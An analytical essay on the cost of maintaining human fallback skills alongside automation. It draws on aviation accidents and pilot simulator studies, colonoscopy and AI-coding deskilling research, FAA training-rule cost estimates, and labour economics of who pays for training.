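# The cost of keeping people able to take over from automation when competitors are cutting costs

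## Human skill as a fallback, and why it needs upkeep

Machines now do much of the routine work of flying airliners, controlling industrial plants and writing software, and a growing share of the work in medicine. The organisations that use them usually count on people to take over when the machines fail. But people lose skills they don't use, so an organisation that wants a human fallback has to keep paying for training and practice, often in tasks the machine would have done faster. Airlines and hospitals have long had to decide whether to keep paying when their competitors stop, and firms that hand work to AI now face the same decision.

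On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night and at high altitude. The aircraft was otherwise sound, and the readings came back within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

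That crew needed reversionary capability, which is the ability of people to do a task themselves when the automation that normally does it fails or is unavailable. An organisation has this capability only to the extent that its individual workers have the skill to do the task, called fallback skill. Some regulators impose a competence mandate, a rule that requires an organisation to keep people trained and practised to a stated level, such as the recent-flying requirements for pilots. Whether an employer maintains fallback skill by choice or under a mandate, the upkeep is a kind of safety tax, which is the money, speed or output that whoever adopts a safety measure gives up.

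### How automation removes the practice it relies on

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why fallback skill declines in workplaces that depend on it. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators monitor automatic control equipment. The designers of such a plant may regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, plus monitoring the equipment and taking over when it goes wrong.

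Operators need regular practice to be able to take over from automation. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. The sense of how far to move a control, and when, fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. When an alarm sounds, something is already wrong with the process, so taking over requires more skill than normal running does.

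Operators who rarely control the process also get worse at diagnosing problems. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build this knowledge by controlling the process and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. An operator who is running the plant also keeps a mental picture of what it is doing and is about to do. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form that picture. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to form it, however well trained they are.

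In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and that the plants were "riding on their skills". She added that nobody could expect later operators to have those skills.

Bainbridge set limits on this argument. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should shut it down automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, no person can respond in time, so the automatic response has to be reliable whatever it costs. The ability to take over by hand matters when stopping is impossible or ruinous, as with an aircraft in the air, and people have at least some time to act. For those cases she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where managers would find that laughable, they would have to provide simulator practice instead, and practising fast,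 accurate reactions requires a high-fidelity simulator. Perhaps the final irony, she wrote, is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may need the largest spending on human training.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies of operators and did not measure skill loss herself. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her argument with case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. Only measurement can show which skills people lose and how much.

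### Which skills fade

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner of NASA's Ames Research Center and three colleagues took such measurements with 16 US airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew similar routes in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with less and less help from the automation, while the researchers scored every significant departure from the assigned course, speed and altitude. Werfelman (2015) summarised the study in *Use It or Lose It*, an article for an aviation-safety magazine.

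The pilots' skill at scanning instruments and handling the controls had held up. With both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls turned off, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases during arrival, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. They left the assigned course once. The differences during arrival and approach were not statistically significant, although only two of the 16 pilots had said they practised this kind of flying at least sometimes.

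The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. The researchers took away the navigation computer and had them use radio beacons, a method they had all learned thoroughly but had not practised recently. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot must break off a landing if the runway is not in sight. Six then failed to fly the published heading. One pilot completed the exercise without an error.

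Without telling the pilots, the researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, and then introduced three failures. When an altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was odd, but only 11 of the 16 checked the other altimeters, and 12 drifted off their assigned altitude. In the last failure, which was similar to the one on flight 447, all the airspeed readings in the cockpit became wrong at the same time. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

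Hours of training are a poor measure of fallback skill if the training covers the wrong things. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three failures than those who said it didn't. Casner's team suspected that such training rehearses a few familiar faults. The pilots whose minds wandered most from the flight also struggled longest with the false airspeed.

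The study had only sixteen volunteers, and nobody had tested them before they moved to automated cockpits, so the decay is inferred from the gap between their steering and their ability to navigate and diagnose faults, and from what they reported about their own training. Some of that gap could mean that navigating and diagnosing faults are harder than steering. Still, the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying altogether for four months kept their hand-eye skill but lost much of their grasp of procedure.

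The most cited figure on AI's effect on human skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether AI was used, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

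This is an observational study in which nobody assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The mix of patients also changed. Detection rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which would also happen if chance had raised those clinics' rates that autumn. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge all of this. In the later period, doctors using the AI found growths in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that difference, which was not significant after adjustment, but a change in patients or workload might.

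Two other studies did not find this effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI and ended no worse than they began. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on 4,712 patients at a single centre in Japan, where detection without AI did not decline over time.

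The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't quite refute the Polish one. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The settings also differ, since the Polish doctors were switching between AI days and ordinary days while the Norwegians had given the system up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, treats the Polish finding as an early signal, which seems right. If the effect is real, reduced attention, which Budzyń and colleagues suspect, is a more plausible cause than lost skill, because three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose the ability to find polyps. Reduced attention might also be cheaper to reverse.

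### Skills that never form

Pilots and senior doctors learned their work before the automation arrived. Bainbridge had a separate worry about the next generation, and Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

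The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the marks (Shen and Tamkin give 17%), and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs most when the machine's code is wrong. This is probably because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical AI user met one. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who handed all the work to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Those groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

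The experiment measured a failure to learn over about an hour, not the loss of existing skills. More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer, although Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior.

Two experiments from later in 2026 also suggest that people who rely more on AI understand their code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game. Students with a coding agent, which edits the program directly, produced better first versions but understood their own code much less well than students whose chatbot would only offer short generic snippets. This result compares two kinds of AI help, not AI help with unaided work. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants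 write one program alone and one with an AI chatbot, then search both for errors the researchers had planted. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they wrote alone and 80% in the code they wrote with AI. Those who relied on the chatbot most and engaged least understood their code worst. Oertel and colleagues also cite two smaller experiments, with 15 and 21 people, that showed no clear difference in comprehension.

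Their timings show why someone would accept the loss. Writing a program took almost 25 minutes alone and under 15 with AI, and searching the AI-assisted code for errors took only 30 seconds longer. On a task that small, the person who skips the practice finishes much sooner, and whatever they failed to learn does no harm until the AI can't do the job.

### A certain cost and an uncertain benefit

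An employer faces the same trade-off on a larger scale. The cost of maintaining skills is certain and recurs every year, but there is a benefit only if the automation fails in a way that a practised person could fix, and much of that benefit may go to someone else.

Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on training to keep its staff in practice, and this prevents one $300 million accident every 200 years. The training saves $1.5 million a year on average, so it is worth paying for. But if passengers, patients, neighbours or taxpayers would bear half the cost of the accident, the firm itself saves only $750,000 a year and loses money on the training. The likely delay before an accident weakens the firm's incentive further. A manager who cancels the training has about a 95% chance of getting through the next ten years without the accident, and for some of those years the staff will still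 have the skills they learned before the cut. Better automation makes the likely delay even longer, which affects how much fallback skill a firm will choose to keep.

A firm also can't easily show what it gets for the money it spends on practice. Casner's pilots steered well, and an observer on a normal flight would have had no reason to doubt them. Their weakness appeared only when the researchers took away the navigation computer and made the instruments give false readings. A competitor that stops paying for practice saves its $1 million from the first year and can cut its prices, and its customers will see no other difference until something fails.

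## What simulator hours, spare staff and slower practice cost

The $1 million in that example was a round number. Real figures come mainly from aviation and surgery, where regulators and hospitals have had reasons to work out what practice costs. Manual practice means doing a task by hand even though automation could do it faster or better. Some of it has to take place in a simulator, so part of the cost is equipment. Practice also takes people away from their normal work, so an employer needs spare staff to cover for them. When people practise on the job instead, the work takes longer.

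### Simulator time

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in a full-flight simulator, a moving replica of a specific aircraft's cockpit with a simulated view outside. In *Flight Simulators* (2026), the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 1,181 flight simulators under federal oversight at the end of 2025, up from 190 in 1990. About 73% of the 2025 total were full-flight simulators. Training in a simulator costs less than training in an aircraft and lets crews practise things that would be too dangerous in flight.

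The fullest public estimate of what this practice costs comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which tightened its training rules after Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. Everyone on board and one person on the ground died, and Congress ordered the agency to require stall training. In the resulting rule, the FAA (2013) told airlines to have their pilots practise recovering from a stall, flying slowly by hand, and flying by hand with false airspeed readings, which the crew of flight 447 had to do. Pilots must also fly some arrivals and departures by hand, because the agency thought continuous use of the autopilot could erode their ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

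To estimate the rule's cost, the FAA needed to know how long the new exercises would take. In June 2012, two of its pilots flew them in an Airbus A330 simulator, completing every checklist. Based on that trial, the agency estimated that the rule would add 30 to 45 minutes to recurrent training, the refresher training that working pilots repeat, and 90 to 135 minutes to a new pilot's initial training. Seven airlines and a pilots' union had complained that the time estimates in an earlier draft were too low. The trial may not have resolved that complaint, since both pilots were already qualified and current on the A330 and an average crew might need longer.

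The agency then assumed that renting a simulator costs $500 an hour, plus an instructor. It treated that price as covering purchase, maintenance and upgrades. Upgrades were a concern because one training company had warned that most simulators lacked the data to reproduce some of the new exercises. The agency set technical standards for simulators in March 2016, according to the FAA's *Air Carrier Training* page. It believed $500 an hour would cover the upgrades, but also calculated the cost at $600 in case it didn't.

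World Airline News reported a total cost of $274.1 million to $353.7 million and a total benefit of $689.2 million, in 2012 dollars, over the ten years from 2019 to 2028. That is a cost of about $27 million to $35 million a year for the whole industry, which had 83 airlines at the time.

Simulators account for less than half of that money. The FAA put the total at $323.1 million if simulators cost $550 an hour and $332.4 million if they cost $600. The extra $50 an hour adds $9.3 million, so the estimate includes about 186,000 simulator hours over the ten years. At $500 an hour, those hours cost $93 million, less than a third of the $314 million in the middle of the agency's range. The rest pays mainly for the time of pilots and instructors, with a one-off $8.2 million for paperwork.

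The cost is small for the industry as a whole but not for every airline. Of the 22 airlines with fewer than 1,500 employees for which the agency had revenue figures, two would pay more than 1% of their annual revenue to comply with the rule. The agency considered exempting small airlines, giving them two more years to comply, or letting their captains train every 12 months instead of every six. It rejected the exemption because small airlines had also had accidents that the training might have prevented, and it rejected the delay because airlines of every size face the same hazards. It said that training captains less often would defeat the rule's purpose of improving safety.

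### The dispute over the estimate

The airlines disputed both the cost and the benefit estimates. To estimate the benefit, the FAA had picked out 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. It scored each one for how much difference the training would have made, then put a money value on the deaths, injuries and damage avoided. Several airlines replied that only the last ten years should count, because flying had become much safer since 1988, partly thanks to new equipment such as terrain warnings. When the agency tried the shorter period, the estimated benefit rose by about 17%, probably because that period still includes two of the deadliest accidents, the Colgan crash and the 2001 crash of American Airlines flight 587, which killed 265 people.

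Southwest Airlines raised a stronger objection. It said that pilots' actions in flight played a part in no more than four of the accidents used to support the earlier draft, and that investigators had not named poor training as the probable cause of any of the four. The agency revised its list of accidents for the final rule, but the estimated benefit still depends heavily on how its analysts scored a handful of crashes. Even so, the benefit would have to fall by almost half before it dropped below the highest cost estimate.

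The main dispute over cost was about how airlines book simulators. The airlines' trade association, along with Continental, United and US Airways, said that the industry standard is a four-hour block and that union contracts can limit how long a pilot trains in a day. An extra 45 minutes costs $375 if simulator time is charged by the hour, but $2,000 if the existing session is full and the airline has to book another block.

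The FAA answered that the industry did not have to use four-hour blocks. It left out the extra cost because airlines had five years to reorganise their training and renegotiate their contracts. It also left out airfares and hotels, assuming that the new exercises would fit into days when pilots were already training. When it tested adding a day of travel, the benefits still exceeded the costs.

The agency's estimate depends heavily on whether the extra training fits into simulator blocks that airlines already book. If every extra 45 minutes required a new four-hour block, simulator rental would rise from $93 million to about $496 million and the total cost to about $717 million, which is more than the benefit. That is too pessimistic, because some sessions have slack and the longer additions to initial training would waste less of each block. But the agency assumed the opposite extreme, that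 every session either had room or could be given room for free. The actual cost is probably in between and will differ from one airline to the next. An airline that does have to rent another block can use the remaining three and a quarter hours for more practice at no extra rent.

The $500 rate dates from 2013, and general US inflation alone would have raised it to roughly $700 by 2026. Companies advertise lower prices to individual pilots, but mostly for simpler machines. Leading Edge Aviation's *Airbus A320 Simulator Hire* offers a simulator, which may not be a full-flight one, for £225 an hour without an instructor. It has a two-hour minimum, so a 45-minute session would cost £450 instead of about £169. An undated list, FlightDeckFriend's *Recency Simulator Price Comparison*, runs from £60 an hour for a Boeing 737 simulator near Gatwick to £300 for a 737 MAX in Gloucestershire. Most of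 the devices on it are fixed-base simulators, which don't move, and the American rule requires a full-flight simulator for the new exercises. An airline budgeting for those exercises would do better to adjust the 2013 rate for inflation than to use these advertised prices.

### Spare staff

While pilots train in simulators, an airline needs other pilots to cover their flights. Recurrent training takes one to three days, twice a year, according to the FAA's *Labor Cost Factors*, a guide to estimating the labour costs of aviation rules and investments. For an airline with 2,000 pilots, that is 4,000 to 12,000 days a year. Assuming each pilot works 200 days and costs $150,000 a year, the airline needs 20 to 60 extra pilots to cover those days, at a cost of $3 million to $9 million a year.

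Hiring those pilots also means training others. Union contracts usually require new pilots to start in the most junior job, so more senior jobs go to pilots already at the airline. Each pilot who moves up needs training for the new job and leaves a vacancy that someone else has to train for.

The FAA illustrates this with an airline that has 2,000 pilots and needs 2% more, or 40. If it flies a single type of aircraft, it has 1,000 captains and 1,000 first officers and needs 20 more of each. Twenty first officers train as captains, and the airline hires 40 new first officers, 20 to replace those who moved up and 20 to fill the new positions. That makes 60 training sessions for 40 hires. With two types of aircraft there are four kinds of job, each of which needs ten more people. All 40 new pilots train for the most junior job, then 30 pilots train for the job above it, 20 for the next and ten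 for the most senior, which makes 100 sessions. With four types the total is 180.

An airline that hires *H* pilots and divides its fleet evenly among *k* types needs *H* × (*k* + ½) training sessions. The airlines' trade association reported in 1996 that an average session cost $23,384, which is $39,321 in 2018 dollars. The FAA checked training companies' prices in 2019 and found that qualifying a pilot on a new type of airliner cost $40,000 to $50,000. The table uses $40,000.

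| Types of aircraft | Training sessions for 40 new pilots | Sessions per new pilot | Cost at $40,000 a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.5 | $2.4 million |
| 2 | 100 | 2.5 | $4.0 million |
| 4 | 180 | 4.5 | $7.2 million |

Real airlines don't divide their fleets so neatly, and some pilots turn down promotions to avoid moving house or losing their pick of schedules. A pilot qualified on the Boeing 757 also needs only four hours of training to switch to the 767, while a full change of type can take 25 days. Still, the example is close to what airlines reported. The trade association estimated in 1996 that each new pilot led to five training sessions on average, slightly more than in the example with four types. The FAA expects the number to be somewhat lower now, because airlines have simplified their fleets and changed their contracts.

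United had raised a similar point about the 2013 rule, arguing that one retirement leads to at least two courses of initial training. The FAA disagreed only about whether to call all of that training "initial". It counted one initial course for the replacement and priced the training for promotions separately.

Training the same number of spare pilots can therefore cost one airline three times as much as another. This gives airlines a reason to keep their fleets simple and to prefer new models that their pilots can fly with little retraining, which was a selling point of Boeing's 737 MAX. Training costs also make spare staff easier to cut than to restore. An airline that lets 40 pilots go saves their pay immediately, about $6 million a year at the assumed $150,000 each. To restore the capacity later, it has to pay for the whole chain of training again and do without existing pilots for days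 or weeks while they train for their new jobs.

### Slower practice

Many jobs have no simulator, so people have to practise on real work. Surgery offers some of the best measurements of what this costs, because hospitals time operations and trainee surgeons, called residents, learn by taking part in them. In *The financial impact of teaching surgical residents in the operating room*, Bridges and Diamond (1999) compared recorded times for 14,452 operations in 62 categories at the University of Tennessee Medical Center in Knoxville, where the same surgeons did some operations with residents and some without. Operations with residents took longer in 46 of the categories, which covered 10,787 of the operations.

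A later study of about twice as many operations, *Effect of Resident Involvement on Operative Time and Operating Room Staffing Costs*, estimated the cost of the delay. It covered 29,134 operations of 246 kinds, and 45 of those kinds took significantly longer with a resident in the room. The average increase was 4.8 minutes, or about $46 an operation at the study's rate of $9.57 a minute. The study put the cost to one hospital at $492,889 a year, equivalent to the cost of the average delay in about 10,700 operations.

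The delay can be longer for particular operations. The American College of Surgeons cites a study in which trainees took 8.8 minutes longer than senior surgeons to do a hip replacement, with no significant difference in complications. Surgeons don't assign cases at random, which weakens all these comparisons. If they do the hardest operations without a resident, the delay will look smaller than it is.

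A price per minute can also exaggerate what a hospital would save by cutting practice. A team that does five operations in a day, each delayed by 4.8 minutes, loses 24 minutes. That is too short for another operation, and the hospital pays the staff until the end of the shift anyway. Cutting practice saves money only if the delays were causing overtime or forcing the hospital to schedule fewer operations. The American College of Surgeons says that longer operations may force teaching surgeons to take on fewer cases, but that the effect on hospital spending is less clear. Simulator practice, by contrast, can cost more than its hourly rate suggests when time is booked in four-hour blocks.

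A similar calculation applies to experienced people who work without automation to stay in practice. If they work by hand for a share *p* of their time, and get through a fraction *s* as much per hour as they would with the machine, they lose *p* × (1 − *s*) of their output. In the experiment by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, programmers worked about 0.6 times as fast without a chatbot as with one. At that ratio, a programmer who worked without AI one day in every 20 would lose about 2% of their output.

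Better AI makes the loss larger. If an AI agent can do a day's work in a few minutes, *s* is close to zero and a day of manual practice loses almost a full day's output. But someone who practises for 5% of their time cannot lose more than 5% of their output this way, however fast the machine becomes. An employer can therefore limit the loss by fixing the share of time people spend on practice, although 5% of a much larger output is worth more money. The formula measures only speed. If the machine's work is also better, people who practise on real customers or patients will give some of them worse results.

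### A budget for one extra session a year

Suppose an airline with 10,000 pilots gives each of them one extra four-hour simulator session a year. Pilots train in pairs, so this takes 5,000 sessions, or 20,000 simulator hours. The rental rate below comes from the 2013 rule, while the hourly costs of instructors and pilots are assumptions.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator rental | 20,000 hours at $500 | $10 million |
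| Instructors | 20,000 hours at $100 (assumed) | $2 million |
| Pilots' paid time | 40,000 hours at $150 (assumed) | $6 million |
| **Total** | | **$18 million** |

The total is $18 million, or $1,800 per pilot, if pilots train on their days off for extra pay. If they train on workdays, the airline may also need replacement crews, which would add to the total.

If each session instead takes up a day on which the pilot would have flown, the airline has 10,000 days to cover. At 200 working days a year, as assumed earlier, it needs 50 more pilots, who cost $7.5 million a year at $150,000 each. The $6 million in pay for the pilots in training is no longer an extra cost, because the airline would have paid them for those days anyway, so the new total is $19.5 million. Adding 50 pilots also leads to the chain of training described above, which takes 75 sessions if the airline flies one type of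 aircraft and 225 if it flies four. At $40,000 a session, this is a one-off cost of $3 million to $9 million.

Simulator rental and travel affect the total more than the choice between days off and working days. At $700 an hour, the 2013 rate adjusted for inflation, simulator rental costs another $4 million. If the sessions require separate trips, an assumed $300 per pilot for travel and a hotel adds $3 million. With both, the airline would spend $25 million to $26.5 million a year, excluding any one-off training.

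This is much more practice than the 2013 rule requires. The agency's estimate works out to about 18,600 extra simulator hours a year for all 83 airlines combined, while this one airline would use 20,000. The airline would probably not have trouble finding simulators. A simulator that runs 16 hours a day, 350 days a year, provides 5,600 hours, so the airline would need the equivalent of about four. Based on GAO figures, about 860 full-flight simulators are already under US oversight, but the airline could use only those that match its aircraft, and many simulator hours are already taken.

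The extra four hours cost about the same whatever crews practice, so an airline that used them for routine hand-flying might spend the full $18 million and do nothing about the weaknesses Casner found.

If the airline carries 100 million passengers a year, which is another assumption, even the higher budget of $26.5 million comes to about 27 cents per passenger.

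## Who pays for the training

An airline that spends 27 cents per passenger on practice may bear only part of that cost. It may recover some through higher fares or lower pay, or have its pilots buy the simulator time themselves. A government may also cover part of the bill. Because others often bear the cost of training, how much an employer provides depends on the share it expects to bear itself.

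### Why a competitive employer would not pay

Economists once argued that employers would train too few people, because rivals could hire the trained workers without paying for the training. According to *Beyond Becker* (1999), a survey of the field, they wanted governments to subsidise training at work as well as schooling. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) agreed that rivals could hire trained workers away, but disagreed that this would lead to too little training.

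His argument concerns general training, which keeps its value when a worker moves to another employer. Suppose a trainee could do $60,000 worth of work this year, and training her would use up $20,000 in lost working time, teaching and equipment. Once trained, she can do $80,000 worth of work a year at any firm. If her employer then pays her less than that, a rival can offer more and still profit from hiring her. Competition therefore pushes her wage up to $80,000, and the firm that trained her gets nothing back.

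An employer that foresees this will train her only if she pays the $20,000 herself, for instance by working for $40,000 during the training year. She has good reason to agree, since she will earn $20,000 more in every later year. Becker writes this as *W* = *MP* − *C*, where *W* is the trainee's wage, *MP* is what she could have produced by working normally, and *C* is the full cost of the training. If the training costs more than she could have produced, the wage is negative and she pays the employer.

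Training still takes place even though rivals can freely hire trained workers, because the person who pays for it is the one who gains. Becker noted that competitors can copy an invention unless it is patented or kept secret, but nobody can use a skill unless the person who has it agrees.

Training that is useful only to the current employer, such as learning its internal procedures, doesn't raise the wage a worker could get elsewhere, so she has little reason to pay for all of it. But the employer loses its investment if she leaves, and she loses hers if she is fired. Becker expected the two sides to share both the cost and the return.

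His example of an employer that ignored this logic was the US military. It paid for much of its recruits' training in flying and machine repair, then paid the trained people less than civilian employers did. It found recruits easily but had trouble keeping them. Well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots at the time had received much of their training in the armed forces, so taxpayers had paid for a large part of the airlines' pilot training.

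### Why some employers pay anyway

Employers sometimes pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) cites large German firms, which spent a net DM 7,500 or more a year on each apprentice, even on conservative estimates. Outside boards examine the apprentices, which suggests that other employers value their skills. American temporary-work agencies also taught new recruits typing and computer skills and paid the full monetary cost.

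Their explanation starts from the fact that changing jobs is costly, so a worker can usually expect to earn less elsewhere than she produces. Her employer can keep the difference as profit, but it gains from training her only if the training widens that difference. If an untrained worker produces $50,000 a year and could earn $45,000 elsewhere, her employer can pay her $45,000 and keep $5,000. If training adds $20,000 to both figures, the employer still keeps $5,000. But if training adds $20,000 to her output and only $13,000 to the wage she could get elsewhere, the employer keeps $12,000. That is $7,000 more a year, so the employer will pay for a course that costs less than the total it expects to gain before she leaves.

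Who pays for the training depends on whether wages rise more slowly than skill. Acemoglu and Pischke show that several ordinary features of labour markets can cause this. Other employers may be unable to tell how good a worker is, or she may have to search for a long time to find an employer that can use her skills. Unions and minimum wages can also narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

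When workers cannot pay for training by accepting lower wages, the employer's expected profit in their model is

(1 − *β*)(1 − *q*)[*f*(*τ*) − *v*(*τ*)] − *c*(*τ*)

where *τ* is the amount of training, *f* is what the worker then produces, *v* is what she could earn elsewhere and *c* is the cost of the training. The chance that she and the firm part is *q*, and *β* is the share she captures of the gain from staying. With a one-in-five chance of parting and an even split of that gain, the employer in the example expects to keep 0.5 × 0.8 × $7,000, or $2,800, of the $20,000 that training adds to a year's output. It will pay for some general training, but much less than would be worthwhile for everyone together.

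International comparisons loosely fit this account. In the mid-1980s, a worker near the top of the US wage range earned about 5.6 times as much as one near the bottom, compared with 2.3 times in Germany. About 72% of young German workers received formal training from their employers, while the share in US surveys was 10% to 17%. Acemoglu and Pischke warn that the surveys used different methods, and the two countries differ in many ways besides wages.

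*Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004) found that narrow wage gaps make employers more willing to pay for general training but are not strictly required. *Wage Differentiation via Subsidised General Training* (Bhaskar and Holden, 2003) argued that a firm that cannot adjust pay to individual ability may offer training to attract better workers.

How much a firm trains its workers may also depend on what other employers do. *Why Do Firms Train?*, by Acemoglu and Pischke, models a labour market that can settle into a state where workers often quit and firms train little, or one where workers rarely quit and firms train more. In the first state, extra training isn't worthwhile for a single firm because too many of the workers it trains leave.

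### How pilots pay

Pilots' initial training fits Becker's argument well because it is useful to any airline and most trainees pay for it. The UK Department for Transport's *Options for Addressing the Cost of Pilot Training* put the cost of a British airline licence at £60,000 to £150,000 and found that most new trainees relied on loans and gifts from their families. *Effects of Airline Industry Growth on Pilot Training* (Valenta, 2018) found that the average price of a British course rose from €54,400 in 2007 to €101,100 in 2017, an increase of 86%, while EU consumer prices rose by 14%.

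A newly licensed pilot then needs a type rating, the qualification to fly one model of aircraft. Valenta reported that many European airlines made new pilots pay for this too, although some offered discounts or paid for the whole course if the pilot agreed to stay. After airlines almost stopped hiring in 2009, agencies began selling placements where new pilots could gain experience. These could cost more than €25,000, on top of the type rating, which is close to the negative wage that Becker's equation allows.

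Becker's solution works only if trainees can find the money. Acemoglu and Pischke show that if trainees can't borrow and the labour market is competitive, no training takes place, even when it would be worth the cost. British airlines and flying schools told the Department for Transport's researchers that Norway offers trainees interest-free loans of about £100,000, and that the Ethiopian and Kuwaiti governments fund training at their national airlines, which pilots repay through reduced salaries. These pilots accept lower wages, as in Becker's solution, but after training rather than during it.

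Some employers pay for training up front and protect the investment with a training bond, a contract under which a worker who leaves early owes the employer money. Republic Airways, a US regional airline, took $20,000 off the $85,000 tuition at its flying school for students who promised to work for it for five years. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Republic Airways takes legal action against former flight students*, the airline sued a dozen students who it said had broken that promise. The students still paid most of the tuition, and the bond covered only the discount.

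A bond can also hold down pay. Ameriflight, a US cargo airline, required pilots to repay $20,000 to $30,000 if they left within 18 to 24 months, according to *Pilots Fight Back Against Cargo Airline Ameriflight's Required TRAP*, a page by the pilots' lawyers at Towards Justice. One pilot, Kathleen Fredericks, would have owed $20,000 at first, $10,000 after a year and nothing after 18 months, McGraw Hill (2023) reported. The pilots alleged that Ameriflight paid below the market rate and that its training had little or no value elsewhere.

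If the pilots were right that the training wasn't portable, then under Becker's argument Ameriflight would pay for at least part of it, and the bond mainly discouraged underpaid pilots from leaving. The bond protected a real investment if the training was portable. The settlement doesn't resolve whether it was. Bloomberg Government's *Pilots Nab First Court Nod for Training Cost Reimbursement Deal* (2026) reported that a judge gave preliminary approval in February 2026 to a payment of $425,000 for more than 50 workers, less than $8,500 each on average. Ameriflight also agreed to give up the unpaid balances.

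Without a bond, an employer may have to match what trained people can earn elsewhere. Large US airlines encouraged pilots to retire early during the pandemic, then hired replacements from regional airlines when travel recovered. GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026) found that average first-year pay for co-pilots at 12 regional airlines rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024, adjusted for inflation. One regional airline also offered up to $150,000 to pilots who stayed. Many such bonus programmes had ended by spring 2025, after the large airlines slowed their hiring.

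Assuming a pilot is paid for 900 hours a year, the extra $41 an hour comes to about $37,000 a year. A four-year degree with flight training cost in-state students about $86,000 in 2021, so the increase alone would cover it in a little over two years, before tax. Pilots who paid for their own training thus got back part of the cost from employers, as Becker would expect. But they could not have counted on this. According to Valenta, European starting salaries fell as low as €800 a month in 2011, and nobody repaid the people who had paid for training just before then.

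### Public money for training

Where neither trainees nor employers will pay enough, a government can pay them to train or make every employer contribute. US hospitals rely on the first approach. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays teaching hospitals a share of the direct cost of employing and supervising residents. It also raises its basic payment for each admission by a fraction equal to

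1.35 × [(1 + *r*)^0.405 − 1]

where *r* is the number of residents per bed. A hospital with one resident for every four beds receives about 12.8% more. The two kinds of payment came to about $10 billion in 2015 and have grown since.

It is hard to say how much training this money buys. Residents earn far less than the fully qualified doctors they become, so by Becker's argument they already bear much of the cost of their training. To that extent, the payments support the hospital more than the training. In 1997, Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would support at most existing hospitals, and many hospitals have since trained more residents than their cap covers. They presumably find the extra residents worth employing without the subsidy, despite the slower operations.

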